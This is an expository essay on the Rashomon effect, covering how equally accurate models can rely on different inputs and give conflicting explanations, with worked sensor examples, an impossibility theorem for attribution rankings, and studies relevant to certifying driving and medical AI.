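reliance = (error after shuffling the input) / (ordinary error)

A reliance of 1 means shuffling doesn't change the error, and a reliance of 2 means shuffling doubles it. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among models in the Rashomon set.

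The ends of the range can support claims about every good model in the class. If even the lowest reliance on an input is well above 1, no model in the class can perform well without using that input. If the highest is close to 1, no good model relies on it much. A wide range means that the data allow some good models to rely heavily on the input and others to rely on it much less.

Calculating the range can be difficult. Fisher and colleagues provide methods for linear models and some more flexible ones, but leave neural networks as an open problem.

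### A car with two sensors

In an example with two sensors, we can calculate the whole range by hand. A car measures the distance to an obstacle with lidar, which uses laser light, and with radar, which uses radio waves. The standardised readings each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.99. The model has to predict the average of the two readings plus random noise with a variance of 0.25.

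The model gives the lidar reading L a weight of w and the radar reading R a weight of 1 − w:

prediction = wL + (1 − w)R

Subtracting this from the target leaves (½ − w)(L − R) plus the noise. The variance of L − R is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02, so the expected squared error is

error = 0.25 + 0.02(w − ½)²

The best weight is ½, with an error of 0.25. A model that uses only lidar (w = 1) or only radar (w = 0) has an error of 0.255. Every weight from 0 to 1 therefore gives an error at most 0.005, or about 2 percent, above the lowest. If the best model is the reference and the tolerance is 0.005, all of these models belong to the Rashomon set.

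Their reliance on lidar is very different. Applying the formula that Fisher and colleagues derive for linear models gives

reliance on lidar = 1 + 2w(0.005 + 0.99w) / error

| Model | Ordinary error | Error with lidar shuffled | Reliance on lidar | Error with lidar stuck at its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar only (w = 0) | 0.255 | 0.255 | 1.0 | 0.255 |
| Equal weights (w = ½) | 0.250 | 0.750 | 3.0 | 0.500 |
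| Lidar only (w = 1) | 0.255 | 2.245 | 8.8 | 1.245 |

The model class reliance on lidar ranges from 1.0, for a good model that ignores lidar completely, to about 8.8, for a good model that uses only lidar.

The last column shows why this matters for safety. If a fault makes the lidar always report its average value, the radar-only model is unaffected, but the lidar-only model makes the same prediction whatever is in front of the car. Its error rises almost fivefold, from 0.255 to 1.245. A test with both sensors working would have given the two models the same score.

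The result depends on the tolerance. If the assessor allowed an extra error of only 0.001, the weight on lidar would have to be between about 0.28 and 0.72, and reliance on lidar would range from 1.6 to 5.2. This range is narrower, but the highest reliance is still about three times the lowest.

The range of reliance on lidar depends even more on the correlation between the two sensors' readings. If the readings correlated at 0.5 and nothing else changed, a model that used only one sensor would have twice the error of the best model. With the original tolerance of 0.005, reliance on lidar would range only from about 2.6 to 3.4. The assessor could then conclude that any good model of this form uses lidar, whichever one the developer trained. In the original example, good models can rely on different inputs because the two sensors nearly always agree.

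With enough data of the same kind, the developer could show that equal weights are slightly better than either extreme. But the lidar-only and radar-only models have exactly the same expected error on such data, so no amount of it could show that one is better than the other. The developer would need a different kind of data for that, such as a recording from a car with a broken lidar.

Another check is to remove lidar from the data, train a new model and measure how much the error rises. Here it would rise from 0.25 to 0.255, because the new model can learn to use radar, so the task hardly needs lidar. But this result would be badly misleading about a lidar-only model already installed in the car. Fisher and colleagues point out that, in general, this check compares two models and does not measure how much either relies on the input.

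Interventional SHAP would reveal the difference between these models, which determines what happens when the lidar fails. Conditional SHAP would hide it by dividing the credit almost evenly in all of them, as it did for the two obstacle sensors that always agreed, so its explanations would be nearly the same across the Rashomon set.

### Choosing a model for its explanation

A developer with many good models can choose the one with the most convenient explanation. Woźnica and colleagues call this x-hacking and propose a measure of how far a set of models allows it. They find the input that ranks among the most important few in the largest share of good models, and subtract that share from 1. A result of 0.6 means that no input ranks that highly in more than 40 percent of the good models. A result of 0 means that at least one input does so in all of them.

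A developer can have a legitimate reason to choose one good model over another. In the sensor example, choosing equal weights would make the car less vulnerable to a broken lidar, and a fault test would confirm this. Marx and colleagues likewise support choosing a model by a second criterion if that criterion is a genuine goal. It is more troubling if the developer tries models until the explanation looks sensible and then presents that explanation as an independent check. The assessor would see one reassuring explanation and might not know about the equally accurate models the developer rejected.

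### The Attribution Impossibility

The sensor example leaves open whether a cleverer explanation could suit all the good models at once. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of inputs by importance cannot. They use three definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one input above another whenever the model's attribution score for the first is higher.
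- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model in the class.
- A ranking is complete if, for every pair of inputs, it puts one above the other. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns whether scores add up.)

The theorem assumes that for some pair of inputs, the class contains two models that order them oppositely. In the sensor example, the model with w = 0.8 gives more importance to lidar and the model with w = 0.2 gives more to radar. The proof that no ranking can have all three properties is short:

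1. Suppose a ranking is faithful to every model, stable and complete.
2. Because it is complete, it puts one of the two sensors first. Say it is lidar.
3. Because it is stable, it also puts lidar first for the model with w = 0.2.
4. Because it is faithful to that model, it must put radar first, which is a contradiction.

If the ranking had put radar first, the same argument would apply to the model with w = 0.8.

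Under Caraker and colleagues' own definition of "faithful", faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness, so they overstate the options when they summarise the result as a choice of any two properties out of three. A ranking that declares lidar and radar tied is stable but not faithful to either model, since each model puts one sensor above the other. The choice of two works only with a weaker definition, under which a faithful ranking must never contradict the model but may leave a pair undecided. Caraker and colleagues in effect use this weaker definition when they recommend averaging scores over many models and reporting ties.

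The theorem's definition of faithfulness also takes the attribution scores as given. If the SHAP scores don't reflect what a model computes, a ranking that follows them still counts as faithful. The problem the theorem describes would therefore remain even if researchers could explain any single model perfectly.

The short proof does not require the two models to be accurate, but a separate theorem covers accurate models. Suppose two inputs are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the data statistically unchanged. Suppose also that swapping their roles in any model in the class gives another model in the class. Then any good model that favours the first input has a counterpart that favours the second and has exactly the same error. Lidar and radar are interchangeable in the example, so the model with w = 0.8 has a counterpart with w = 0.2.

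### What the computer-checked proof covers

Caraker and colleagues checked their mathematics with Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. The project contains 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The check exposed two contradictions in an early version of the axioms.

The impossibility theorem uses none of the 16 axioms. It assumes only that some models rank the inputs in opposite orders. The results about how strongly a model favours one input also require a description of how training works.

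The main quantitative result is about boosted trees, which are models that add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. If two inputs are closely correlated, the one that the first tree happens to use captures most of the information they share, and later trees have less reason to use the other. For two equally useful inputs with correlation ρ, the formula for the imbalance is

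(importance of the input used first) / (importance of the other) = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.9, this gives 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. One input would appear more than five times as important as the other, and a different random start could reverse their order.

This ratio depends on nine axioms. One is that an input's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees use it to split the cases. Others specify how many splits each input gets. Lean confirms that the formula follows from these axioms, but it cannot confirm that they describe real boosted trees.

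The formula matched experiments only roughly. At a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues measured ratios of splits between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. The formula assumes that a tree captures all the available information from an input, but a single split captures at most about 64 percent of it for normally distributed data. Correcting for this lowers the prediction for the shallowest trees to about 2.1, close to the measured 2.0. For the deepest trees, the ratio was already 2.2 at a correlation of 0.3, where the formula predicts 1.1, so something other than correlation caused most of the imbalance. Caraker and colleagues advise treating the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

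The imbalance also depends on the kind of model. Lasso, a form of linear regression that drops inputs it can do without, may keep one of two correlated inputs and give the other no importance at all. In a random forest, the trees train independently, so chance differences tend to average out and the two inputs end up with similar importance. (The argument for random forests is informal and is not part of the Lean proof.)

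### How often rankings change

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They ranked each model's inputs by average SHAP score and compared pairs of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10 percent of the models disagreed with the majority about which input was more important.

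By this standard, 52 of the 77 datasets, or 68 percent, were unstable. The share was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93 percent for the rest.

A dataset counted toward the 68 percent if it had even one unstable pair of inputs, and a dataset with a hundred inputs can have thousands of pairs. The figure therefore does not mean that 68 percent of rankings are wrong, or that most of a typical ranking is unreliable. The changes might all be near the bottom of the ranking, where few people would care about them.

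Caraker and colleagues describe 68 percent as a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. They calculate that the survey would detect a pair with a true disagreement rate of 10 percent only about a third of the time (elsewhere in the paper, they put this at about 60 percent). But chance can also inflate the figure. By the same calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5 percent would cross the threshold about 7.5 percent of the time, and this has many chances to happen in a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs. The survey is good evidence that rankings often change somewhere when developers retrain a model, but weaker evidence for the exact percentage.

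The datasets were also mostly tables from a standard collection for comparing machine-learning methods. They are more like the ventilator records than a car's video, so the survey cannot show how often explanations of driving models would change. Spieker and colleagues' measurements of driving scenes are more direct evidence of that.

### Where the theorem does not apply

Correlated features can still have a stable importance ranking. Caraker and colleagues retrained boosted trees 50 times on a breast cancer dataset. A perimeter measurement and an area measurement, which had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, swapped places in the ranking about 48 percent of the time. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but differed more in importance, and it swapped only 2 percent of the time. Each model had a different test set, which probably exaggerates these rates. In a set of loan records,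 the applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was consistently about three times as important, and none of the correlated pairs was unstable.

To apply the theorem to a product, an assessor therefore has to show that good models with opposite orderings exist for that product. Two correlated inputs are a reason to look for such models. For the car with two sensors, the calculation shows whether they exist, but for a large neural network someone would usually have to train models to find them.

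The theorem also applies only to rankings. An explanation such as "the model uses at least one of the two distance sensors" does not rank anything and is true of every model in the sensor example, so retraining would not make it false. However, it is less informative than a ranking and would not show whether the car can cope with a broken lidar.

The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from explaining a single model faithfully. If engineers establish that the model in the car gives lidar a weight of 1, this remains true however many other good models exist, and they can use it to predict that the car will fail when the lidar fails. But they can't infer from the weight that lidar is the better sensor, or that the next version of the model will rely on it too.

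## How much do explanations differ between equally good models in practice?

Equally good models can rank their inputs differently, but a developer who retrains a driving model might still get much the same explanation every time. The most direct evidence comes from Spieker and colleagues, who in September 2025 published the first measurements of how much explanations differ between equally good models of real driving scenes.

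### Finding what made the car act

The models in the study have to identify which object caused a car's action, such as stopping, but they do not drive the car. The scenes come from nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second driving videos. A companion dataset, DriveLM, adds human labels for the objects that mattered to the driver's decision. Together they provided 2,131 scenes with both an action by the car and a labelled object.

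The models take scene graphs as input rather than video. In a scene graph, each object is a node, and a link between two objects describes how they relate in each of five frames. For example, a pedestrian may be labelled "very close", "close", "far" or "very far" from the car. Other labels describe their relative position and motion.

Spieker and colleagues trained two kinds of model on these graphs. The boosted trees take as input the car and one other object at a time, and score how likely that object is to have caused each of 12 actions, such as going straight slowly or steering left at normal speed. The model's answer is the object with the highest score for the action the car took. The graph neural networks use the whole scene to predict the car's action. An attribution method then finds the object that contributed most to the score for the action the car took.

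A model counted as good if it achieved at least 95 percent of the best model's performance on validation data. All 100 boosted-tree models passed, and their performance differed by no more than 2 percent. Only 32 of the 116 networks passed. The researchers then used SHAP to rank the features behind each model's answer, such as the distance label. The trees had 42 features and the networks had 45.

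### Measuring agreement

Fleiss' kappa measures whether the models put the same features on a short list, ignoring the order. Each model marks its top *k* features as important and the rest as unimportant, and the formula corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If models agree on 90 percent of the labels and chance alone would produce 80 percent agreement, kappa is 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

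Kendall's W compares complete rankings. For each feature, it adds up the ranks that the models give it:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of models, n is the number of features, and S measures how far the features' totals are from their average. If all the models produce the same ranking, the totals are as spread out as possible and W is 1. If the differences between the models cancel out completely, the totals are equal and W is 0.

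### What the driving study found

The trees agreed moderately on the complete ranking, and the networks hardly at all:

| Models | Answers included | Average W | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | All | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Boosted trees | Correct only | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Graph networks | All | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Graph networks | Correct only | 0.14 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

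W is easier to interpret when converted to the average correlation between two models' rankings, (mW − 1)/(m − 1). For all answers, this is about 0.31 for the trees and 0.04 for the networks. An assessor who knew how one network ranked the features could therefore infer almost nothing about how another equally good network ranked them.

Spieker and colleagues take the doubling of W from 0.07 to 0.14 as a sign that the networks agree more when they are right. The increase may instead come from counting fewer networks in each scene. Random rankings from m networks have an average W of 1/m, which is 0.03 for 32 networks and 0.14 for seven. If only one network is correct, W is 1, which could explain the highest value in the table. The kappa results also conflict with Spieker and colleagues' interpretation, since the networks that were right agreed less about the top features than the full set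 did.

Agreement on the few most influential features looked much better, with a kappa between 0.6 and 0.9. As more features were included, agreement fell among the networks but stayed steadier among the trees. This would reassure an assessor, who probably cares more about the top three features than about the order of those far down the list.

However, it is unclear how encouraging these results are, because the paper describes the chance term Pₑ in two ways. It mentions both the overall distribution of the two labels and a uniform distribution, and cites a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one half. Under that version, two random lists of one feature each, out of 42, would score 0.91, because most features would be labelled unimportant in both. Random lists of five would score 0.58, and random lists of 20 about 0. If the researchers used this version, the formula could account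 for much of the agreement on the top features. The trees' steadier agreement on longer lists would then be better evidence that they use similar features.

### Good alternatives or bad habits?

Spieker and colleagues suggest two causes for the disagreement. One is redundancy in the data. A pedestrian who is close to the car in one frame is usually still close in the next, so a model could use either frame to reach the same answer. The other is excess capacity, because a large neural network can represent the same decision in many ways and training may settle on any of them. The trees stopped growing when their performance levelled off, which may have left them fewer ways to differ.

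These causes have different consequences for safety. Two models that use neighbouring frames have different explanations but might be equally safe. A model with too much capacity may have learned a coincidence, such as a position beside the car that often coincided with stopping in these particular videos.

The data cannot be used to separate these cases because people labelled the relevant objects, not their features. Three models that correctly pick the pedestrian as the reason the car stopped get the same mark, even if one relies on the pedestrian's distance, another on the pedestrian's movement and the third on a coincidence. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest further tests on altered scenes, for example with the relevant object left out.

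They also call the ambiguity an inherent property of the problem rather than just a product of the models. The results give only limited support for this. Agreement differed greatly between trees and networks, even though they worked from much the same scenes, so the kind of model seems to matter a good deal. The study tried only one type of tree model and one network design, so it cannot show how much disagreement would remain with other types or designs.

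### Policies that act identically

In driving, a model's decisions also affect what it encounters next. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) studied this in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, using a small simulation where a taxi must complete five passenger trips without running out of fuel. A policy chooses the taxi's action in each situation. They computed an optimal policy and trained 100 neural networks to imitate it from the same examples but with different random seeds.

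The world was small enough to check the networks' behaviour exactly, which is a much stronger test than comparing average accuracy. A program traced every situation each policy could reach, along with the probability of every outcome. Of the 100 policies, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five trips.

The 82 policies nevertheless ranked their ten inputs differently. Gross and colleagues list nine rankings that at least two policies shared. All nine have the same top four inputs: whether the task is finished, the fuel level and the taxi's two coordinates. The order of these four varies, and the passenger's location and destination shift in rank near the bottom. These differences are real, but smaller than if some policies relied on the fuel level and others ignored it.

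Some of these differences may come from situations that never arise. Gross and colleagues averaged the importance scores over all situations in the training data, but checked for identical behaviour only in situations the policies could reach. Two policies could therefore count as identical even if they acted differently in an unreachable situation.

The hidden differences mattered when the task became longer. The researchers tested five of the identical policies on more trips than in training. With six trips, the chance of success ranged from 50 to 100 percent. With seven, it ranged from 0 to 100 percent and averaged 42 percent. With eight, one policy had a 23 percent chance of success and the others had none. An exact check of the original task had not revealed that the policies would differ on longer ones.

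A majority vote among the five policies always completed seven trips, which was much better than picking a policy at random. But it always failed at eight trips, where one of the five sometimes succeeded.

The researchers also built a "permissive" policy, which allows any action that at least one of the five would choose. They report 100 percent success for it even with ten trips. This means some way of choosing among the allowed actions always succeeds, but a taxi would still need to know which action to take at each step. The immediate benefit was easier verification, since the program had to examine 6,209 situations instead of 72,064.

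The experiment shows that policies that behave identically in one setting can fail differently in another, but not that an assessor could have used the rankings to predict which would fail. Gross and colleagues leave the connection between particular rankings and particular failures to future work.

### Which random choices matter

Developers can control some of the randomness in training, so it helps to know which sources of randomness change the explanations. Apicella and colleagues varied the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. They used three tabular datasets and two image datasets, and compared explanations only when two networks gave the same answer.

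On the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap between the networks' most important features, while changing the order of the examples or the dropout usually produced more. The differences between these sources of randomness were smaller for images. The results were broadly similar across four attribution methods.

The networks' predictions also varied. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, average accuracy stayed between 85.7 and 86.8 percent whichever source of randomness the researchers varied. But at least two of the good networks disagreed about the category for up to about half of the test images. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains simpler pictures of clothes, there was such disagreement for typically less than 20 percent of the test images.

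The overlap between the image explanations hardly changed when the researchers tightened or loosened the accuracy tolerance between 0.1 and 3 percentage points. A developer could get the same explanation every time by fixing the random seed, but only because that produces the same network every time. Other seeds might still lead to equally good networks with different explanations.

In an earlier study, *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) found similar disagreement. They trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news articles, changing only the starting weights, and kept those within 5 percent of the best accuracy. These networks' outputs were nearly indistinguishable on average, but their lists of top features usually differed greatly.

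The size of the difference depended on the measure used. On the tabular data, gradient-based explanations could look similar when compared by their numerical scores but quite different when compared by their top features. A small change in two nearly equal scores can reverse their order, so a ranking may exaggerate a minor difference between models. A numerical distance, however, can hide a change in which feature matters most.

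### When explanations agree

More training data can bring explanations closer together. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of model on increasing numbers of examples from five tabular datasets and calculated SHAP scores at each size. With fewer than 128 examples, the explanations varied widely. On three of the datasets, they steadily converged as the sample grew. The other two showed no clear trend. On one, the task was so easy that the models agreed almost from the start, and on the other they never performed well.

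The researchers defined the consensus as the average explanation of the same models trained on the most data. This accounts for part of the convergence, because the explanation of a model trained on nearly all the data will tend to resemble an average that includes the model's own final explanation. The study also left out neural networks. More data of the same kind would not settle every disagreement, such as the one between the lidar-only and radar-only models.

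How much explanations differ also depends on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, adapted a language model to several classification tasks, training 200 copies for each. They compared explanations from equally accurate copies on texts that those copies all classified the same way.

In one artificial task, each sentence contained either "John" or "James", and the name determined the answer. The explanations were almost identical. The researchers then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" identified that class. The correlation between each explanation and the average of the others fell to around 0.7 for that class. Explanations were also more stable for sorting scientific abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics than for separating news from opinion, probably because the abstracts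 contain more telling words. (The news articles were also longer and in French, which could account for some of the difference.)

An explanation may therefore be stable across models only because the data contain one obvious clue. If every photograph of a bear had snow in it, 200 classifiers might all rely on the snow, and their explanations would agree.

Broader explanations may be more stable than detailed ones. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compared attribution maps by image region, and these comparisons stayed highly consistent when the researchers retrained two kinds of image network. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) studied networks that plan delivery routes. Retrained copies agreed more often on the broad type of constraint behind a decision, such as delivery times, than on the most influential location. But different attribution methods disagreed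 about which type of constraint mattered most, so agreement between copies did not show that the explanation was right.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Some explanation methods produce different results when run twice on the same model. SHAP software usually relies on random samples, so two SHAP rankings can differ even if the models are identical. Researchers who explain each model only once may mistake this noise for a difference between models.

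Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured the two effects separately by retraining models with the explanation settings fixed, and then keeping a model fixed while changing the 100 background examples that SHAP uses to fill in missing values. Retraining generally caused more disagreement between explanations on the two smaller datasets, which had 392 and 988 cases. Changing the background examples caused more disagreement on the two larger datasets, which had about 45,000 cases each.

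The noise could even change which feature ranked as most important. For one neural network trained on the larger credit dataset, two SHAP runs on the same case gave different top features 42.9 percent of the time. On the small datasets, the usual top feature for that type of network ranked first in about 96 to 97 percent of runs.

Removing the noise does not necessarily make the explanation more accurate. When Hwang and colleagues summarised the background data by grouping similar cases, repeated runs agreed much more closely, but the top three features often differed substantially from those SHAP produced with the full training data.

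The studies of equally good models handled sampling noise differently. Müller and colleagues repeated the sampling-based explanations ten times on each model and increased the number of samples until the variation stopped falling quickly, which reduced the noise but didn't eliminate it. They also found that the software's default SHAP settings used too few samples for many of the networks. Gross and colleagues, Apicella and colleagues, and Loncour and colleagues avoided sampling noise by choosing methods that give the same result every time. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that the models themselves differ, although these methods can still misrepresent what a model computes.

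In one experiment, Caraker and colleagues gave each retrained model its own test set and found that 37 percent of feature pairs had an unstable order. The figure fell to 23 percent when they used one test set for all the models, so more than a third of the apparent instability had come from explaining the models on different cases.

Spieker and colleagues used the same scenes to explain every model, so their results do not have that problem. But they report no check on SHAP's noise. They could have run SHAP 32 times on a single network and calculated W. A value near 1 would have shown that noise did not cause the low agreement between networks, while a value near 0.07 would have meant that noise alone could explain it. Their dataset is closer in size to those where retraining mattered more, but this is weak reassurance because the models and inputs are so different. The driving study is good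 evidence that a single SHAP ranking may change after retraining, but much weaker evidence of how differently the networks work.

### What nobody has tested

The scene graphs also leave out much of what a driving system has to do. They start with objects that have already been found, while a real car first has to find the pedestrian in camera images or other sensor data. Equally good detectors could rely on different parts of those images, and the study could not have revealed this. It also did not measure whether models with different explanations would brake differently.

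As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained many equally good copies of a full perception system, or of an end-to-end driving system (one trained model that turns sensor data into a planned path), and compared their explanations. Research on image networks gives some reason to expect differences. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports that three training runs on the same kind of data, differing only in the random seed, produced three different patterns of explanation. Methods for exploring sets of good models are new even for images. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes its method as the first to approximate such a set for computer vision, and the method covers only networks that classify images by comparing them with learned examples.

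Recent work on end-to-end driving has focused on explaining existing models. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, break a trained model's internal activity into concepts people can recognise. They report that suppressing concepts linked to errors improved measures such as collision avoidance and compliance with traffic lights. This is interventional evidence about the models they changed. Someone would have to retrain those models and look for the same concepts again to find out whether the result carries over.

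Such a study would need more than a few copies. When Apicella and colleagues estimated what share of their networks counted as equally good, the typical uncertainty was about 10 percentage points with ten networks and 3 with 100. Training 100 networks is cheap if they are small, but would be very expensive for complete driving systems.

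## Do other equally good models matter if only one is certified?

A developer who applies for certification submits one trained model with fixed weights. The developer could have trained many others, but none of them will be in the product. Supporters of explanations can therefore object that the Rashomon effect is irrelevant. If engineers have faithfully explained the model in a car, their explanation is evidence about that car, whatever other models would have done.

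### What the objection gets right

A fact about a model, such as its reliance on lidar alone, is still true however many other models exist. Engineers already accept this for ordinary software. Two teams can write different programs from the same requirements, and engineers don't normally reject a review of one program because the other works differently.

The objection also fits current aviation policy. EASA intends to start by barring safety-related AI from learning in service, so the model used in flight should be the one the assessor examined.

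Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, consider the same objection for mathematical proofs, which are much stronger evidence than attribution scores. They trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the random seed and stopping training once each network reached 99.4 percent accuracy. A program then tried to prove, for each of 100 images, that no change to the pixels below a set size could alter the network's answer. At one setting, it succeeded for an average of 54 images per network, with a standard deviation of 29 images between networks, even though the standard deviation in their accuracy was only 0.06 percentage points.

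A developer could respond by submitting the network with the most proofs. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning the model on its own test results. They add that a large improvement from a new random seed gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the task.

Their objection doesn't invalidate the proofs. If a network's answer for an image cannot change, this is true however the developer chose the network. But the proofs cover only 100 images, and the choice can mislead an assessor about the rest. Le and Cao checked this by splitting the images into two halves. For the digits, networks with many proofs in one half also had many in the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97. For a set of images of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31. (That figure is very uncertain with ten networks, and an image without a proof is not necessarily a weak point,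 since the program gave up after five minutes.)

The frozen-model objection is therefore sound for the inputs someone has checked. A safety case also has to cover pedestrians nobody has photographed, and for them the assessor needs a reason to think the model will keep working the same way.

### What test scores leave open

A high test score may not provide that reason, though many developers would offer it. They would presume that a model that does well on thousands of new examples has learned something close to the right rule. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed why this inference can fail in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training and test data may not determine which of several differently behaving models the developer gets, which they call underspecification, and the result may then depend on the random seed.

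They contrast underspecification with a more familiar problem. Doctors sometimes draw in ink around a suspicious mole, so a model trained on photographs with these markings has to use the ink to get the best possible score. All the best-scoring models will share this fault. With underspecification, only some good models have a fault, and they can't be identified from their scores.

The researchers looked for underspecification by retraining the same kind of model several times with trivial changes, usually a new random seed. They confirmed that the models scored nearly the same on the ordinary test, then ran stress tests on them, each of which checks a particular behaviour the ordinary test leaves out.

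| Task | Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs, standard network | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Classifying photographs, larger network trained on more data | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Photographs with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
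| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0 to 96.5% correct | Correlation between the model's gender associations and the share of women in each job: 0.26 to 0.51 |

For the photographs, the ordinary scores barely predicted which networks would do best on the corrupted images. A developer who chose the network with the highest score would have had little reason to expect it to handle corrupted images better than the others.

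D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in a system that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions and tested them on a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Performance varied more between versions on the new camera than on the ordinary test. Two of the versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the fifth. The new camera had only 287 test images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample was unlikely to account for the extra variation. In a parallel experiment on skin conditions, the variation seemed to exceed sampling noise for only one skin type, and the researchers call that result exploratory.

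Their genetics experiment is the most relevant to explanations, because anyone could read the models. They built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so researchers commonly keep one from each cluster, and each model kept a different selection. The models did about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied far more on non-British ones, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. Each model's weights faithfully explain its predictions, but readers can't tell from the weights whether a variant affects eye pressure or merely accompanies another that does, which may matter a great deal in a new population.

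### Later evidence

These experiments used older image and language models, but researchers have since found the same problem in newer systems. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model six times using 460 hours of audiobooks, starting from identical weights each time. On new audiobook recordings, the six runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a more varied collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on audiobooks did worst.

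A model about four times as large showed a smaller gap, with ranges of 0.06 and 2.66 points over three runs. More training data from more varied recordings also reduced, but did not eliminate, the seed's effect on differences in accuracy between groups of speakers. Ginjala and colleagues could not separate the effect of the amount of data from that of its variety. Training for longer on the same recordings did not help.

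*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that if two training runs of the same medical imaging model can differ significantly, a developer needs stronger evidence to claim that one kind of model outperforms another.

Some findings are more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of 50 training runs of language models, found that accuracy was generally consistent between models of the same size, except for two runs in which training had visibly gone wrong. But it measured accuracy on standard benchmarks, where underspecified models can agree. Le and Cao also cite a 2023 study by Jordan in which networks that did better on one set of test data did no better on average on a second. Some differences between training runs are therefore just luck with the test examples. Such luck probably does not explain the photograph results, because when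 D'Amour and colleagues tested the same networks on pictures of objects in unusual settings, accuracy varied more than chance would explain, while on the ordinary test it did not.

These experiments show only that a good score cannot reliably identify the models that would fail. None of them tested whether an explanation could have identified those models.

### How much the other models should affect an assessor

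I think stress tests can also help show that the certified model is one of the safe ones, so the explanation doesn't have to show this on its own. For example, if hospitals are going to buy a new camera, the developer can test the model on photographs from that camera. But nobody can test every such change, and for the untested ones an assessor has to judge how likely the model is to have a hidden fault.

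The other models can help with that judgment. Suppose a developer trains 100 pedestrian detectors with equally good scores, and experiments show that 95 respond to people and five to crossing stripes. Before seeing any explanation, an assessor could be about 95 percent confident that a detector picked at random is sound. With a 50–50 split, that confidence would fall to 50 percent.

Suppose an attribution method produces a sensible map for 95 percent of sound detectors and 30 percent of faulty ones. A sensible map would raise the assessor's confidence to about 98 percent in the first case, where the fault is rarer, but only 76 percent in the second. Even if the map and the certified detector were identical in both cases, the assessor should reach different conclusions, because the explanation might be wrong and the other models indicate how common the fault is.

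If the method never produced a sensible map for a faulty detector, the assessor could be certain in both cases and ignore the other 99. The frozen-model objection therefore depends on a method that reliably rules out the fault in question, and tests of attribution methods so far give little reason to assume this. The calculation also assumes that the developer picked a detector without looking at the maps, but an applicant who is free to choose among good models can pick the one with the best-looking maps.

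### When the model changes

A model can change after it is certified. Since the end of 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will make and test them, and the risks they involve. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

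Suppose such a plan lets a manufacturer retrain the ventilator network on records from more hospitals, provided that its accuracy stays above a set limit. The original network relied mainly on sedation and breathing, but the retrained one relies on the ventilator's mode, and so perhaps on decisions doctors have already made. It is just as accurate, so the manufacturer has followed the plan. But the explanation in the original application still describes the original network, which hospitals no longer use.

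The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement. The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the text adopted in 2024, under which a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn in service, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the provider must document, including the planned changes, their effect on performance and signed test reports. The provider does not have to compare explanations from before and after a change.

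In an experiment by Caraker and colleagues, explanations drifted over 31 rounds of retraining, and the rank correlation between feature rankings fell from 1.0 to 0.18. One experiment cannot show how quickly a medical device's explanations would change, but it is a good reason not to assume that they will stay the same.

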